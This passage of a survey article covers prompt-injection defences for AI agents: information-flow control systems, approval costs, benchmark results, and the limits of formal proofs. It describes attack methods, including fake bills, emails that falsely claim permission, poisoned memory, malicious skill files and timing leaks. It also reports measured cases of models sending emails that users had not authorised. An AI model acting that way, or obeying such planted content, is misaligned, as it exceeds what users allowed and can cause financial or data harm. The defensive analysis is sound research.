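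Ma and colleagues also found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user's request named no action and the agent had to take its instructions from the retrieved text. Strict policies block many requests of this kind. Ma and colleagues argue that people usually leave some details out when they use an agent, so a benchmark of precise requests may understate both the danger and how much useful work is lost in preventing it.

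AgentDyn is a harder benchmark with longer tasks in shopping, software development and daily life. According to *StepGuard* (2026), it also includes helpful instructions from third parties, so an agent that ignores everything in retrieved text will fail. Ma and colleagues say its results show that fixed, narrowly defined tasks understate both how often attacks succeed and how often defences block legitimate work.

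### Approval is also a cost

Many products rely on the user to catch a bad action. For example, GitHub Copilot's chat in the Visual Studio Code editor runs read-only tools without asking but requests approval for others. Frequent requests lead to confirmation fatigue, in which people start to approve actions without considering them. Requests can also be hard to judge. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, Claude Code asks the user to approve a single line that changes folder, edits a settings file, runs a test script and saves the output.

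*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers usually make the wrong comparison. They score a secure agent on what it can do without any approvals, then compare it with an unprotected agent that may do anything. In a real product, the unprotected agent would have to keep asking for approval. The paper proposes measuring autonomy, the share of consequential actions that an agent can carry out safely without asking.

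In practice they report the total number of approvals an agent needs on the tasks it completes, and the share of tasks it completes with at most k approvals each. Suppose an agent attempts four tasks, completes two with no approvals and one with two approvals, and fails the fourth. Its total is 2, and it completes 50% of tasks with no approvals and 75% with at most two.

One study compared four agents on AgentDojo's 97 tasks. The first asks the user before every consequential action. The second is the same agent with labels, and asks only when an action would break a policy. The third is FIDES, which also hides untrusted data. The fourth, Prudentia, is built on FIDES, but its planning model also knows the policies and can try to plan actions that don't break them.

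Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each action. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, a single endorsement can replace ten approvals. But a mistaken endorsement is more dangerous than a mistaken approval, because the agent will then treat everything in that email as trusted.

With GPT-5, the average results were:

| Agent | Approvals in total | Tasks completed with no approvals | Tasks completed with any number |
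|---|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 52.0 | 35.1% | 72.3% |
| With labels | 40.4 | 43.4% | 72.3% |
| FIDES | 41.3 | 57.1% | 78.9% |
| Prudentia | 7.3 | 72.7% | 80.0% |

The first agent needed about three approvals for every four tasks it completed, while Prudentia needed about one for every eleven. By this measure, information-flow control saves the user work, although the same policies seem burdensome compared with an agent that never has to ask for approval.

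Prudentia's advantage over FIDES depends on the model. With GPT-4o, Prudentia needed 23.8 approvals and FIDES only 7.8. The total excludes approvals on failed tasks, so an agent can lower it by failing more often, but that doesn't explain why FIDES also completed more tasks without any approvals.

No people took part in these tests. Kolluri and colleagues counted the actions that broke a policy when there was no attack, and assumed that a user would approve each one. They also assumed that a user would refuse any action caused by an injection. The study therefore measures how often an agent would interrupt a user, but not whether the user would decide correctly. It also counts only approvals needed for security, though a user might still want to check an action in case the model misunderstood the request.

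Prudentia did even better on WASP, a benchmark for agents that use a web browser. Attacks diverted the ordinary agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and website, but never diverted Prudentia. With every model, Prudentia completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent, and it needed no approvals. But the users in WASP only ask the agent to post a comment or upvote a post, so the agent never has to read untrusted text to decide what to do next.

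### Tokens and time

Secure agents query models more often and give them longer instructions, which makes the agents slower and more expensive to run. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured CaMeL on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. For the median task, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent.

Kolluri and colleagues estimated the cost per task with the same model. Depending on the suite, the ordinary agent with labels cost 0.4 to 1.1 US cents, FIDES 1.5 to 3.3 cents and Prudentia 3.9 to 6.3 cents. In banking, Prudentia cost about ten times as much as the ordinary agent. Prudentia's instructions are long, and it takes extra steps to explain its plan before it reads hidden data. The researchers had not tried to reduce these costs. A few cents is little to pay to avoid an interruption, but the delay may matter more. With o4-mini, the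 ordinary agent took an average of 3.6 exchanges with the model per workspace task, and Prudentia took 7.3.

ELBA took about three times as long as CaMeL on AgentDojo, mainly because it queries the model again after reading data, while CaMeL writes one program at the start. Those extra queries also help ELBA complete more tasks. Type checking adds very little time by comparison. The Scala compiler usually checks a piece of tacit's code in under a second, and in the customer service tests the agents had to rewrite at most 8% of what they wrote.

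## What can still go wrong when the proof holds?

A proof about an agent establishes one property under certain assumptions, and an attacker can do harm that the property doesn't cover. For example, if a user tells an agent to pay a bill using the details on it, a fraudster can steal money by supplying a fake bill. The assumptions can also fail in a real product, perhaps because hostile text from an earlier session is still in the agent's memory. Several companies now restrict their agents with ordinary code, and Microsoft has begun to add data labels, but systems with machine-checked proofs are still at the research stage.

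### Paying whatever the bill says

In one of AgentDojo's banking tasks, the user names a text file and asks the agent to pay the bill in it. The request doesn't give the amount or the account number, so the agent has to take both from the file. If an attacker has replaced the file, an agent that does what its user asked will pay the attacker.

Labels record where data came from. Here, the genuine bill and the false one would come from the same folder, so a monitor that decides by label must allow both payments or refuse both. Garby and colleagues conclude that information-flow control can stop the false payment only by forbidding the agent to act on any untrusted file.

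FIDES treats its planning model's context as untrusted once the model has read a file. Costa and colleagues report that this blocked many banking tasks, such as scheduling a payment or updating the user's details, and they regard these failures as intended. Randori can instead endorse the file by marking it as trusted, which led it to pay the attacker in two runs. Without endorsement, three tasks that involve acting on a file became impossible. CaMeL's developers also saw this attack succeed once and placed it outside their threat model.

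Garby and colleagues write that four independent systems have reached the same limit, but only Randori and CaMeL reached it for the payment. With the other two, tacit and FIDES, the remaining "attack" was a planted hotel recommendation that the agent quoted to its user.

Defences aimed at the model or its input have trouble with bills too. ASIDE represents data differently from instructions inside the model. In *Heads of Security* (2026), an ASIDE model opened a genuine AgentDojo bill and repeated its contents but never paid it. Ma and colleagues found that the classifier PIGuard removed almost all of a standard attack but let a plausible false bill through unchanged, and the agent paid it. Requests for payment are normal in bills, so there was no unusual command for the classifier to detect.

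As *Indirect Prompt Injections* points out, the planted text in AgentDojo's bill-paying task overwrites the real bill, so an agent cannot pay the right account and can at best refuse to pay.

Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, distinguish authorisation security (an agent never does anything its policy forbids) from overall safety (it causes no harm). Their design, Trinity, sends every action the model proposes through a checker made of ordinary code. If the checker is correct and nothing bypasses it, no output from the model can cause an action that the policy forbids. But Bhattarai and Vu acknowledge that Trinity doesn't prevent harm through permitted actions. For example, a policy that permits payments may permit payments to fraudsters.

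### When the agent can't tell whether a claim is true

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injection*s, by Sahar Abdelnabi and Eugene Bagdasarian, argues that attacks will increasingly rely on false claims instead of hidden commands. In one example, the sender of an email requests a travel refund and adds that the department head has approved it. The agent should act only if the approval is real, but an agent that ignores everything in such emails will also ignore genuine approvals.

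The paper analyses such cases using contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2004. According to the theory, a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of its setting. A doctor may send a test result to a specialist, for instance, but not to the patient's employer. Five parameters describe a flow, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply them to an agent's actions as well:

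| Parameter | Question for the agent | In the refund email |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who made the request? | An employee, or someone posing as one |
| Receiver | Who gets the result? | Whoever owns the bank account |
| Subject | Whose data or interests are at stake? | The company, which would pay |
| Information type | What data or action does the request involve? | A refund of travel costs |
| Transmission principle | On what authority? | The department head's approval |

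An attacker can make a wrong action look right by supplying a false value for any of these, such as a forged sender or an invented approval. An agent that gets all five right must still judge whether the action is legitimate. For example, an email might say that an important client has been waiting since Monday and the company could lose the account. A quick reply helps the user if this is true, but if it is false, the email is an attack. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian therefore argue informally that any fixed rule will either block some legitimate requests or accept some false ones.

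An appendix formalizes part of this argument. Suppose an action is appropriate in one situation but not in another, and an attacker has made the second look exactly like the first to the agent. The agent must then act with the same probability p in both. It carries out the attack in the second situation with probability p and blocks the appropriate action in the first with probability 1 − p. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is ½ or more.

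The proof is correct, but it applies only where such a pair of situations exists, which depends on what the agent can check. It also doesn't show that attacks must succeed, because a developer can choose p = 0. A monitor that refuses every payment based on a file sets p = 0, but then the agent can't pay genuine bills.

Choosing p sensibly requires an estimate of how common attacks are. If one bill in 1,000 is false, an agent that refuses every bill turns away 999 genuine ones for each fraud it stops. That is worthwhile only if paying a false bill does more than 999 times as much harm as refusing a genuine one. But attackers who learn that an agent always pays will send more false bills, so the estimate won't stay accurate for long.

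### Emails that claim permission

To test existing defences, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian used 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair differed in only one clause. One version contained a claim that the assistant already had permission to act, for example under a company policy, while the other had a neutral clause, such as a statement that an automated reply would be fine.

They first tested two versions of Prompt Guard, Meta's classifier for detecting injections, on the emails. They measured performance with AUROC, the probability that the classifier rates a random email claiming permission as more suspicious than a random neutral one. The two versions scored 0.43 and 0.59, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The classifiers were unlikely to do well because they were given only the emails, and whether a claim of permission is false depends on what the user said. But most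 filters on incoming mail have the same limitation.

They then tested two models as email assistants: Llama 3.3 70B, and SecAlign 70B, which is the same model with extra training to resist injections. In half the tests, the user asked only for something like a summary, so the assistant should not have sent anything. In the other half, the user authorised replies. The table shows how often each model sent an email:

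| User's request | Email | Llama 3.3 70B | SecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary only | Neutral | 49.8% | 85.1% |
| Summary only | Claims permission | 54.0% | 88.2% |
| Replies authorised | Neutral | 97.3% | 99.7% |
| Replies authorised | Claims permission | 97.7% | 99.8% |

SecAlign sent far more unauthorised emails than Llama, the model it was built from. The false claims made little difference, adding 4.2 percentage points for Llama and 3.1 for SecAlign. Both models failed mostly by exceeding the limits of the user's request. The developer's instructions may have encouraged this, because they told the assistant to send emails when appropriate without asking the user.

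SecAlign was also worse than Llama at warning users. Both models were asked to summarize about 4,300 emails containing human-written injections and flag anything suspicious. Neither model obeyed the injections, but Llama flagged 89.8% of them and SecAlign only 54.6%.

A newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, sent an unauthorised email in fewer than 1% of 150 sampled cases. Adaptive attacks raised that to 96.7%.

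Models can overstep their authority without an attacker, too. In another 100 cases, a colleague's email asked the assistant to do an internal job and to email an outsider, but the user had authorised only the internal job. GPT-5.2 emailed the outsider in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user also said that external messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and zero for the other two. A runtime monitor could enforce that requirement every time, since ordinary code can check a recipient's address.

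### Checking the claim

An agent program can verify some claims before it acts. Costa and colleagues note that mail servers can authenticate a sender's address. A company can keep approvals in a database that outsiders can't edit, and a payment system can compare the account number on a bill with the one on file for the supplier. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that a trusted check can remove the ambiguity. If the program looks for the department head's approval and finds none, the false refund email no longer looks the same as a genuine one, so the theorem doesn't apply to that pair.

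Each check can confirm only certain claims. A verified address shows which account sent an email, but a thief may be using the account. An approval record shows that the department head approved a trip, not that the receipts are real. A new supplier has no account number on file, so someone has to approve the first payment in another way. If a message claims that a client will leave unless somebody replies today, no database can confirm it.

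The theorem assumes that someone has already decided which norm applies. But colleagues may disagree about whether an assistant should share their calendars with a client, even when they agree on the facts, and users often give only a vague description of what an assistant may do.

### Seven assumptions about the installation

Relative security, which limits an agent's leaks to those of an injection-proof agent with the same plan, is a property of a mathematical model. Dongol lists seven conditions that a real system must meet for the theorems to apply:

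| Assumption | What it requires | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted execution | Trusted code runs the plan, and the model can't skip or change a step | The developer puts the plan in the prompt and relies on the model to follow it |
| Complete mediation | The monitor checks every tool call and every read of untrusted text, one after another | The agent also has a browser that the monitor doesn't control |
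| Mediated reads | Untrusted text enters the context only after the monitor allows the read | The program loads the latest emails into the prompt before the monitor starts |
| Silent denials | A refused request has no effect that the attacker can see | The agent posts an error message on a public page |
| Limited observation | The attacker can't see the monitor's state or the agent's internal steps | Showing the user a reply loads an image from the attacker's server |
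| Fresh sessions | A new session clears everything the model kept from untrusted text | The agent saves notes about an email and loads them the next day |
| Trusted channels | The attacker can't write to any source that counts as trusted | Outsiders can add invitations to the user's calendar |

The monitor must decide one request at a time, a requirement that is easy to overlook. If it allows one email per session but the program checks two requests at the same moment, both checks may happen before either email is sent, so both emails go out.

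The assumption that each session starts fresh does not hold for at least one product. TechRadar reported an attack, CoSnitch, that used Copilot's permanent memory. *Bad Memory* (2026) compares such attacks to a web attack in which a site stores hostile code and serves it to later visitors. It notes that AgentDojo focuses on attacks within a single session, so a good AgentDojo score is not evidence that an agent's memory is safe.

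Clearing an agent's history can also make its judgement worse. In 300 test conversations by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, a user allowed an assistant to handle certain requests from another person, who then asked for something the user had not allowed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied 29.9% of the time when it had seen no earlier requests, but 7.0% of the time when it had already seen some legitimate ones. A fresh session has to clear those earlier requests because they are untrusted text.

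### Wrong labels, bad rules and hostile descriptions

A monitor can enforce its policy perfectly and still let data leak if the labels it relies on are wrong. In a 2026 post, Microsoft suggests that developers could apply information-flow control to existing tools using the tools' own annotations. A tool marked as read-only and as having no contact with the outside world could then run without a check. If the annotation is wrong and the tool does contact an outside server, private data can leave without breaking the policy.

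A policy can also allow too much. *Prompt Injection Flaw Leaked Private Code via GitHub* (Cross, 2026) describes a flaw in GitHub's Agentic Workflows that let an outsider obtain private code by posting an issue in a public repository. The security company Noma disclosed the flaw in July 2026. The workflow had permission to read every repository in the organisation, so it was allowed to read the private code.

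The software that applies a rule may also be faulty. According to Zhou and colleagues, a March 2026 update to Claude Code introduced a fault that made it compare only the first part of a combined command with its list of forbidden commands. Even without that fault, rules that examine a command's text can miss what the command does, because a short command can start a program that does almost anything.

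A hostile tool description can put a harmful step in the agent's plan from the start, unless the agent plans without reading tool descriptions, as ACE does. Dongol's proofs do not cover these attacks.

The same danger arises with skill files, which give an agent instructions for a particular job. *AgentSpy* (2026) describes 25 runs in which a skill file directed a coding agent to a malicious script, and the agent carried out the planted behaviour in 18 of them. The harmful commands were in the script, so a person who reviewed only the skill file would not have seen them.

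Timing can reveal data even if every message is harmless. Odersky and colleagues explain that an agent's code could leak one bit by taking longer to process private text when the text has some property. At one bit per run, an attacker could learn a ten-digit phone number in 34 runs, because 2³⁴ is more than the ten billion possible numbers. This assumes that the attacker can measure the delay reliably, but language models' response times vary a lot, so a real attack would probably need more runs.

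### What companies have put into products

Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, includes a security module based on information-flow control, but Microsoft gives no theorem for the module. If a developer turns the module on, the agent can hide untrusted content in variables and query it through a quarantined model. When a call would break a policy, the program blocks it or asks the user.

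Microsoft has also released a prototype gateway that adds labels for tools that don't supply their own. Someone still has to set up each tool by describing the structure of its results, writing a function to compute their labels, and writing or choosing a policy. The company wants to add labels and policies to the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, but it hasn't yet agreed on a proposal with the protocol's community.

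Other companies offer coarser controls. Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore Policy checks an agent's actions against rules in a separate policy language, which Odersky and colleagues describe as little more than access lists. Google's Chrome limits which websites an agent can read or change, according to Zhou and colleagues. Claude Code can run commands in a sandbox that restricts access to files and servers. But if a sandbox lets an agent read a private file and contact its cloud-hosted model, it won't stop the agent from sending the file to the model.

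| System | Status | What ordinary code does |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Product feature | Applies permission rules, asks for approval and runs a sandbox |
| Chrome | Product feature | Limits the websites an agent can read or change |
| Bedrock AgentCore Policy | Product feature | Checks actions against written rules |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Shipped, but developers must turn it on | Tracks labels and checks tool calls |
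| GitHub's connector | Optional feature | Labels results for other software to check |
| GitHub Copilot's command-line agent | Experimental | Checks labels for some GitHub tools |
| Microsoft's gateway | Open-source prototype | Adds labels and policies to other tools |
| Flowsh, tacit and LLMbda | Research | Tracks data or restricts code more closely |

Coding agents still rely heavily on approvals. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert et al., 2026) cites Anthropic as reporting that users approve about 93% of Claude Code's permission requests and pay less attention as requests accumulate. Most of those requests may have been harmless, but a user who has approved dozens in a row could easily approve a dangerous one.

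Flowsh, which Kim and Trampert's team developed largely at Microsoft, is a shell, the command line through which an agent runs other programs. Nobody can reliably predict what a command will do, so Flowsh runs it in a sandbox and records which files and servers it reads. It holds back file changes until it has checked their labels. It checks network requests before sending them, because data that has reached a server can't be taken back.

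In one example, an agent downloads a research paper containing an instruction to install a program, which then tries to send out a confidential design document. Flowsh stops and asks the user for approval, with a warning that confidential data may leak. An ordinary approval request would show only the command.

Kim and colleagues compared Flowsh with a permissive sandbox that required approval for any action it couldn't guarantee was safe. On office-style work, Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task, but its completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, it needed 22.5 times fewer approvals, and its completion rate was 9.7 points lower. None of the 19 attacks succeeded, even when the attacker fully controlled the model's output after an injection. Like FIDES, Flowsh assumes that tool descriptions are trustworthy.
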